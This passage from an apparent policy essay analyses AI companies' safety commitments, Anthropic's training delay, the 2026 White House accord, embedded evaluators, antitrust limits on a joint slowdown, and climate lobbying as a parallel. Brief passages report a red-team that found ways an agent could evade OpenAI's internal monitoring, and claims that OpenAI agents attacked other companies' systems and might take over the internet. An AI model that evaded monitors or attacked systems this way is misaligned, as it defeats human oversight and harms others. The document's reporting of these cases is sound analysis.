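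Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think the true figure is slightly higher. A six-week delay has so little effect mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the run that starts in January can use them.

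Two or three days is a poor measure of the delay's whole value, because slowing the world down was not its main purpose. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment and other safety projects. If 100 people spend six weeks on that work, they will contribute about 12 person-years. Whether that makes the next model safer depends on what they find, which no model of AI timelines can predict.

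Amodei also promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so the paper is not independent support for Lifland's result. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

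The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the promise is nearly worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop.

Anthropic wants the law to make every company wait 60 to 90 days, but on its own it is willing to wait only 14, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. The company describes the 14 days as an experiment and may extend it, but the gap gives a rough idea of how much restraint it thinks it can exercise while its rivals remain free to race.

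Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before and may have been recovering anyway. But it counts against the idea that financial markets make even a short delay impossible.

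All of this happened after Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. The company held back more in the ten months after it weakened the promise than in the two and a half years under the stronger version, mostly because its models had become more dangerous. A company's written commitments are thus an unreliable guide to its behaviour, since it may show more restraint than it promised or less.

### Promises made with governments

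A government can ask all the leading companies for the same promise at once, so each company at least knows that its rivals have heard the same request. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, a day before Anthropic suggested that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Goldstein, of the Council on Foreign Relations, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks political deadlock in Washington will last for years, so only the companies can contain the risks in time, though he calls this a long shot.

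The Biden administration obtained the first set of joint promises in July 2023 from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House. Their eight commitments included testing models before release with help from outside experts, protecting unreleased model weights, helping people recognise AI-generated content, and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The promises were meant to last until laws covered the same subjects.

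*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into specific, checkable actions and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

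The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and they get no credit for measures they keep private. A score can also be too high, since a company may publish a policy and not follow it. OpenAI scored highest in the same year that its testers complained about having only days to evaluate new models. Wang and her colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

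The next promises were more demanding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

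By late 2025, well after the deadline, twelve companies had published frameworks. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready in time for Paris, missed its own later deadline for the final version, and finished it in August 2025. Other signatories published nothing comparable, and the governments that had organised the summit imposed no penalty.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best features of all twelve would have scored 52%. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make it pause development, although this was a large part of what they had promised in Seoul. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low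 score doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its promise. But if a company never defines an intolerable risk, no one can tell whether it has kept its promise to stop when it reaches one.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of outside experts grades companies on their policies, published research and answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. No company received higher than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over very advanced AI. The grades depend on the judgment of panelists who tend to be worried about AI, but companies can at least use the grades to see where others are ahead of them.

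A 2025 dispute shows how hard it is to enforce such promises. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public in March but did not publish a safety document until about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and had earlier described the March version as experimental. The commitments didn't define what counted as a release, and no one had the authority to decide whether Google had broken them.

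### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese or European developer.

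Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems their developers didn't mean them to enter.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
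3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the auditors and the internal teams.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". But none of the four layers lets one company inspect another. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished, according to Basu.

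In Seoul, companies promised not to build a model whose risks they could not control, but nobody was to inspect them. The accord adds an outside auditor and makes directors responsible for acting on the auditor's findings. Unlike the Seoul commitments, however, it doesn't describe any risk that would oblige a company to stop, so a company could satisfy all four layers and still develop models as fast as it can.

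The accord originally had no deadlines, but officials from the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the six companies at a meeting on 3 December, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

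It is too early to say whether the companies will comply. The government's interest gives them some reason to, since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that angering this administration can be expensive. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and missing a date agreed with him in person would be more awkward than missing one set at a summit abroad. But the administration has asked for auditors and board meetings, and it is likely to be satisfied if the companies provide them, regardless of what the auditors find.

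Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems and would benefit from a rule requiring them, but the concern has precedent. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while Enron was paying it tens of millions of dollars a year in audit and consulting fees. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors of listed companies and limited what other services they could sell to the companies they audited. AI auditors have no equivalent supervisor and no agreed standard to audit against.

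### Why rivals need to be able to check

A promise restrains a race only if it changes what other companies expect. Suppose two companies each think there is a 60% chance that the other will be careful, and each would need to be more than 80% sure before being careful itself, as in the assurance game in the previous section. Both then sign a pledge. If a careless company would sign as readily as a careful one, because signing is easy and nobody will check, the signatures carry no information about who will be careful. Each company's estimate stays at 60%, so both still race.

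Suppose an outside evaluator inspects the rival. The evaluator catches a careless company three times out of four and never accuses a careful one. Out of 100 such rivals, all 60 careful ones would pass, and so would 10 of the 40 careless ones. A rival that passes therefore has a 60/70, or about 86%, chance of being careful, which is enough to make restraint worthwhile. If the evaluator caught only half of the careless companies, the chance would be 60/80, or 75%, and the race would continue, so a weak audit can be almost as useless as none.

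Inspection works here because the company wants to be careful if its rival is careful too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so evaluators would help only if their findings led to a penalty or let other companies retaliate later.

Companies can also make their promises more credible by giving something up to keep them. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of its intentions than its signature on the accord, because a company that cared only about speed would not have given up six weeks. But outsiders learned of the delay from Anthropic itself, after it had begun, and a rival cannot easily tell whether Anthropic delayed a training run for safety or was not ready to start it.

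### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

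OpenAI's arrangement, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
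| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | The organisations publish independently |
| Company's powers | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

An earlier exercise at OpenAI gives some idea of what such people can find. One researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring. The researchers also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the exercise began, a gap that no study of published documents could have uncovered. OpenAI now monitors every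 such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Evaluators like these could address several weaknesses in the companies' promises. They can see models before release and during internal use, when companies have often relaxed their safeguards. They can check whether a company's framework matches what its staff do. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if both agreed, it could tell each company whether the other is keeping its promises without passing on trade secrets. Neither company has announced such an agreement.

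If careful companies can easily prove their care, a refusal to admit evaluators also starts to look suspicious. Economists have long observed this effect among sellers. Once those with good products disclose their quality, buyers assume the worst about the rest. This version of the race to the top doesn't depend on anyone admiring Anthropic. The effect is weaker when a company has another plausible reason to refuse, and an AI developer can always cite the risk of leaks.

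Bank examiners work for the government, which can fine a bank or order it to change, whereas METR can only publish, and it is there because the companies invited it. Even access and legal power are not always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, and the Fed's own review concluded that they had been too slow to force the bank to act.

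Redactions and delays matter more in a race than in banking, because a rival deciding this month whether to rush a model gains little from a report that appears in six months. Six people also cannot follow everything in a company with thousands of employees, and evaluators who work with the staff every day may come to share their outlook. Most importantly, the companies that have given outsiders the most access are among those that already talk most about safety, while the trust that would slow a race depends on what the least careful competitor is doing.

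## Agreements between rivals and the law against collusion

If each AI company would slow down as long as its rivals did, they could agree to slow down together and let evaluators check. But such an agreement could be illegal, because American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Legal risk therefore joins commercial pressure as a reason for the fourth premise, that firms cannot easily bind one another to hold back.

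Suppose two bakeries compete on the same street. Both would earn more if they both kept their prices high, but each can win customers by undercutting the other, so bread gets cheaper. The bakers are in a prisoner's dilemma, which benefits everyone who buys bread. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, stops the bakers from escaping the dilemma by agreeing on a price.

Two AI firms that agree to be careful look a lot like the bakers. In the earlier example of a race, joint restraint raised each firm's expected payoff from 30 to 50. A slowdown could also let real companies spend less on data centres and charge more for older models. The same agreement could therefore protect the public from a catastrophe and increase its signers' profits.

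### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so if Anthropic delayed a model and OpenAI noticed and delayed one too, neither would break it as long as each company decided for itself.

Courts judge agreements in two ways. Some, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal *per se*, or in themselves. Whoever brings the case need only prove that the firms made the agreement, and the firms cannot defend it by showing that it had a good purpose or did no harm.

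Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The firms can answer that it also helped competition, for example by creating a product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

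Nobody knows which test a court would apply to a joint AI slowdown. Plaintiffs would call it a limit on output. The companies would reply that judges usually condemn arrangements automatically only when they know them well, and that a limit on the speed of improvement is new to them. In the closest American precedent, the Justice Department in 1969 accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution from cars. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt, so the case left the question open. It also differs from an AI slowdown because the technology allegedly delayed would have protected the public rather than endangered it.

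Individuals convicted of collusion can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers who sue can recover three times what they lost. In the worked example, losing a lawsuit over customers' losses of 20 per firm would cost each firm 60. If the firms thought they had a one-in-three chance of losing, the expected cost to each would be 20, which would cancel everything it gained by agreeing to be careful.

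### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society that made the rule argued that price competition would push engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed buildings and bridges could kill people. This is very similar to the argument that competition leads AI companies to neglect safety.

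The Court rejected this argument. The justices reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so firms could not use "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Engineers who thought competition was too dangerous in their profession had to persuade Congress. The justices also worried that an exception for every potentially dangerous product would leave little of the Sherman Act.

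The decision still allows companies to cooperate on safety in ways that help competition. Customers cannot easily tell a safe model from an unsafe one, so companies could argue that a shared test gives buyers better information. That argument is much weaker for a limit on the pace of development, because such a limit mainly benefits people who may never buy an AI product. In the worked example, each fast firm imposed an expected harm of 500 on outsiders. A judge who considers only how an agreement affects competition in the market for AI services would leave out that harm, even though preventing it is the best reason for the agreement.

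### The September 2026 proposal

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for companies to improve AI more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents have attacked other companies' systems. He worries that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI might go wrong, but that an extra year or two would be far more useful now.

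The proposal had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI could advance. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that the second step raised legal problems. He asked the US government to mediate the companies' talks, or at least allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

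Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, though their replies committed them to less than the headlines suggested. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but neither statement limited how fast OpenAI could develop AI.

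On 14 September Altman added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin work on safety. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

That same day Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, objected to companies asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that the regulations would keep out new competitors and the exemption would let existing companies stop competing with one another. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic.

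### The lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a proposed class action on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, so that subscribers get less for their money. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

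Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They argue that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, because Amodei requested a waiver, and intended to go ahead anyway, because Altman refused to wait for one. The complaint does not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns.

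The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty is proving an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs in such cases have had to offer facts that make an agreement plausible, and showing that rivals behaved alike is not enough. An executive can praise a competitor's essay without promising to do anything. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more, because it confirms that three of the companies were talking privately. But they could have talked about testing or security without discussing how fast to develop new models.

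It is also hard to show that subscribers lost anything. The plaintiffs sued six days after the alleged agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in November. To calculate damages, a court would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement and how much more they would have been worth to a monthly subscriber.

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, objected to the alleged agreement on different grounds, warning that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control its safety through private agreements, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). This is in tension with the claim that subscribers are suffering because AI is improving too slowly. The two are compatible if Rowley thinks elected officials should decide the pace, which is close to what the Supreme Court told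 the engineers.

News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December. Even if the companies win, the lawsuit may make executives more careful about what they tell one another. Lawfare quotes one leading developer as expecting that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. Such statements help firms trust one another in an assurance game, but after *Buist*, a company's lawyers may worry that a plaintiff will call them invitations to collude.

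### Does the industry need an exemption?

The case for an exemption is strongest for explicit agreements on the pace of AI development, because company directors are unlikely to approve a promise that could lead to prison sentences and triple damages, however good their reasons. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may also deter less controversial work, such as joint safety testing, information sharing and resource pooling, even when the benefits are clear.

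In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted the agencies that enforce it to explain what companies may do. One pointed out that officials can change or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. Another would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, because companies might otherwise drift into competing less.

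Guidance would only partly reassure companies, because it does not bind judges or stop customers from suing. One of the experts argued that the *Professional Engineers* decision may bar agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If so, the agencies could promise not to bring a case themselves, but a private lawsuit like *Buist* could still succeed.

Other experts on the panel thought existing law was good enough. One suggested leaving safety to a standards body. Another preferred regulation, because the leading developers had already shown they would not put safety first. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests.

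The harshest critics think the companies want an exemption to protect their position. Companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term means building defences against new competitors. People who favour much stricter control of big technology companies have also been critical. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes its own way to organise safety talks. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, called the industry's attempts to regulate itself "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act, in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

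Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on its terms. If it applied only to the most advanced models, smaller developers could catch up while the leaders waited. But requiring licences or tests that only a very large company could afford would keep newcomers out, as Ferguson fears. An exemption could therefore allow limits on the leaders' own models while forbidding any agreement about prices, customers or smaller rivals. It could also expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it.

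Antitrust law also cannot explain all of the companies' inaction. Each can slow down alone, publish its safety research and invite outside evaluators without anyone's permission. Altman's statement that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption suggests that the law was not the main obstacle to that work.

### What companies can lawfully do together

Congress reduced the antitrust risk of joint research with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which it later extended to joint production and to organisations that set standards. Courts must judge the activities the Act covers by their effects on competition. Participants that notify the government pay only actual damages, rather than triple, if they lose an antitrust lawsuit. AI companies could use the Act to develop tests or study alignment together. But it generally does not protect an agreement that restricts the participants'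 other research, so it would not cover an agreement to slow AI development.

Shared standards could slow development indirectly. Suppose companies agree not to release a model until it passes a certain safety test, which usually takes two months. A company that makes its model safe sooner can release it sooner, so the companies still compete. A rule that makes every company wait 60 days, however safe its model, looks more like a limit on output. Courts usually judge standards by their effects, and view a standard more favorably when outsiders can help write it and the reasons for it are technical.

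Companies can use a safety standard to keep out a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes in its electrical code, and they won 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a plastic-pipe maker's antitrust verdict against one of the steel-pipe makers. If the largest AI companies write a standard, smaller developers will have similar reasons to ask who voted for it.

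The AI industry has an organisation for sharing safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and managing dangerous models. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people misusing them, and worrying new capabilities. Membership gives a company no immunity from competition law, so a promise to slow down made at the Forum would carry the same legal risk as one made elsewhere.

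Companies that want more certainty can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In April 2020 medical suppliers used a fast version of this procedure to cooperate on distributing protective equipment. A letter could in principle cover a slowdown in AI development, but the department can change its mind, and the letter would not stop customers or state governments from suing. In December 2024 the department and the FTC withdrew their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and Lawfare proposes that they issue general guidance confirming that they will judge good-faith safety research by its effects.

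The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Pete Hegseth threatened to use this law against Anthropic, but another part of it lets the government approve companies' voluntary agreements to help national defence. The government has to find a threat to national defence and supervise the companies' meetings. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement then have a defence against antitrust lawsuits.

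Such an agreement might cover an AI slowdown, because the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids. But past agreements have mainly helped companies supply more, including tankers for the military and medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using the Act to help companies produce less would be new, and it would need support from an administration that has so far shown little enthusiasm for slowing down.

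Congress has the most options. It could exempt only conversations about safety from antitrust law, much as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks, or it could exempt an agreement on pace. It could also make every company wait before using or releasing a powerful new model, as Amodei proposed in November. The companies would then need no agreement with one another, because the law would require each of them to wait.

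| Route | Sharing safety information | Slowing down together | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research under the 1984 Act | Yes | No | Does not protect limits on members' other research |
| Shared safety standards | Yes | Indirectly, if the tests take time | Large firms may use them against rivals |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | No | Gives members no immunity |
| Business review letter | Yes | Possibly | Customers and states can still sue |
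| Defense Production Act agreement | Yes | Possibly | Needs government approval and a link to national defence |
| Act of Congress | Yes | Yes | Needs a majority and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto |

The legal routes that could cover a slowdown depend on the government's help, and the strongest protection from antitrust law depends on its approval. Companies can leave an agreement approved under the Defense Production Act, and only Congress can make a slowdown compulsory. Without any approval, a company that kept to an illegal agreement could not sue a rival that broke it, because courts will not enforce illegal contracts.

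Companies have much more legal freedom to lobby together. Since a 1961 case about railways, the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when companies lobby for rules that hurt their competitors. AI companies may therefore lawfully campaign together for or against a limit on the pace of development that they could not lawfully adopt by agreement among themselves. This strengthens the pattern Olson's theory predicts, that the same few firms find it easier to lobby together than to hold back together.

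### Other countries and government programmes

An American exemption would not protect companies from competition law elsewhere. The European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including competition over technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. EU law does allow some restrictive agreements that promote technical progress, but customers must receive a fair share of the benefit. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's competition chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, so the Commission might be sceptical of a joint slowdown.

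British law has a similar exception, and it also lets ministers exempt agreements for exceptional reasons of public policy. They did this in 2020 so that supermarkets could work together to keep food on the shelves during the pandemic. Britain could probably allow a slowdown faster than the United States, but most of the companies that would have to slow down are American.

Competition law can restrict agreements between private companies, but it does not restrict a government's orders to its own AI laboratories or its treaties with other governments. Joint restraint is therefore harder when private companies lead AI development, an obstacle that nuclear governance did not face. The US government could change the law if it wanted the companies to slow down.

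## Corporate cooperation on climate change

The argument's fifth premise is that companies have seldom solved shared problems by themselves. Climate change is the usual example. Companies have had more than 35 years to deal with it, and researchers have studied their record closely.

### Why emissions are a commons problem

Suppose a cement company could spend $50 to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide that would do $200 of damage around the world. The world would gain from the cut, but if the company's owners bear a millionth of the damage, they would be paying $50 to save themselves a fiftieth of a cent. A rival that didn't pay could also sell its cement for less. Millions of companies and billions of people are in the same position, which makes emitters what Olson called a latent group, one that is unlikely to act without compulsion or individual rewards.

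The cement company might still welcome a law that made all its rivals pay the $50 too, since it would lose little business to them. A coal mining company would not, because even a fair limit on emissions would shrink its market. Climate change therefore combines a collective action problem among companies with a conflict between companies and the public, the two situations that Askell and her co-authors distinguished.

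### The Global Climate Coalition

In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that global warming had begun. A year later the National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition to oppose mandatory limits on emissions. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, reconstructs the coalition's history from tax records, archives and interviews. Governments had just forced companies to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the coalition's founders wanted to avoid similar rules for carbon. Membership grew from 16 organisations to 79 in two years. Electricity companies and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45% of members on average. Oil and gas organisations made up 15%, but a trade association represented all the major oil companies.

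The coalition argued that the science was uncertain, that limits would cost too much, and that poorer countries would have to accept them as well. In December 1995 its own scientists reported that nearly all climate sceptics' arguments were false and that people were changing the climate. The coalition kept telling the public that the science was too uncertain to justify binding limits.

The Global Climate Coalition's work cost its members very little. In 1994 a company paid between $2,500 and $10,000 in dues, and the coalition's recorded lifetime spending was $8.3 million. In 1997 it joined other trade associations in a $13 million advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that required rich countries to cut their emissions. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 that July, before the advertisements began, against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously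 harmed the American economy. President Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify Kyoto, and President Bush abandoned it in 2001. In talking points for a meeting with the coalition that June, the White House credited the group's advice as part of the reason.

It is hard to tell how much of this the coalition caused. Several claims about its influence come from its own reports, and its staff had an incentive to impress the members who paid them. The Senate's unanimous vote also suggests that many senators would have opposed the treaty anyway. The coalition sent a 25-person delegation to Berlin in 1995 but failed to stop governments from agreeing to negotiate binding limits, and its attack on a leading climate scientist the next year also failed.

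The history fits Olson's theory closely. Companies that had not cooperated to cut emissions could easily cooperate to campaign against a rule, because a campaign doesn't need every firm. BP left the Global Climate Coalition in October 1996, yet the coalition had its greatest success the following year. Members began to free ride only after Kyoto, when the coalition tried to raise money for another campaign and most of them thought the Senate would block the treaty without their help. One official told Brulle that "the appetite just wasn't there". Most of the big oil and car companies had left by 2000, and the coalition soon closed.

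### What Exxon's scientists projected

Ignorance does not explain the companies' behaviour. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares 16 temperature projections, made between 1977 and 2003, with the warming that followed. The projections come from 32 internal Exxon documents and 72 scientific papers by its researchers. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error. On average, the projections put warming at 0.20°C per decade, about the same as academic and government models of the period.

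The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% means perfect agreement with observed temperatures and zero means no better than assuming temperatures would not change. Exxon's projections averaged 67%. Those Hansen showed Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

In public, Exxon stressed doubt about climate science. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not yet understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions or to justify drastic measures, although Exxon's own researchers had been making such predictions for two decades.

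Two of the study's three authors have given expert help to plaintiffs in climate lawsuits, which is a reason to read their commentary with some care, though anyone can check their calculations. University scientists had reached the same conclusions as Exxon, and five of the 12 documents containing projections were published papers, so Exxon was not hiding a discovery that nobody else had made. The study does show that a company can understand a danger as well as anyone and still work against limits on it.

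AI companies differ from Exxon in that several of their leaders talk openly about catastrophe. Governments therefore don't have to overcome an industry campaign denying the danger, which removes one obstacle to regulation, but companies still stand to lose just as much from a limit.

### Lobbying over the Waxman-Markey bill

The Waxman-Markey bill, which the House of Representatives passed in June 2009, is the closest the United States has come to a national limit on emissions. It would have cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. Companies would have needed a permit for each tonne they emitted, and could have traded permits with one another. The Senate gave up on passing such a limit in July 2010.

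The economist Kyle Meng writes in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all recorded federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. In 2019, he and fellow economist Ashwin Rode set out to measure the effect of that spending. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* summarises their method.

Meng and Rode first had to work out which companies would gain from the bill and which would lose, without relying on what the companies said. They used a prediction market, where people bet on whether such a law would pass. A contract that paid $1 if it passed and sold for 50 cents implied a 50% chance. They compared these prices with share prices. If a company's shares tended to fall by 0.5% whenever the bill's chances rose by ten percentage points, certain passage would presumably have cost the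 company about 5% of its value.

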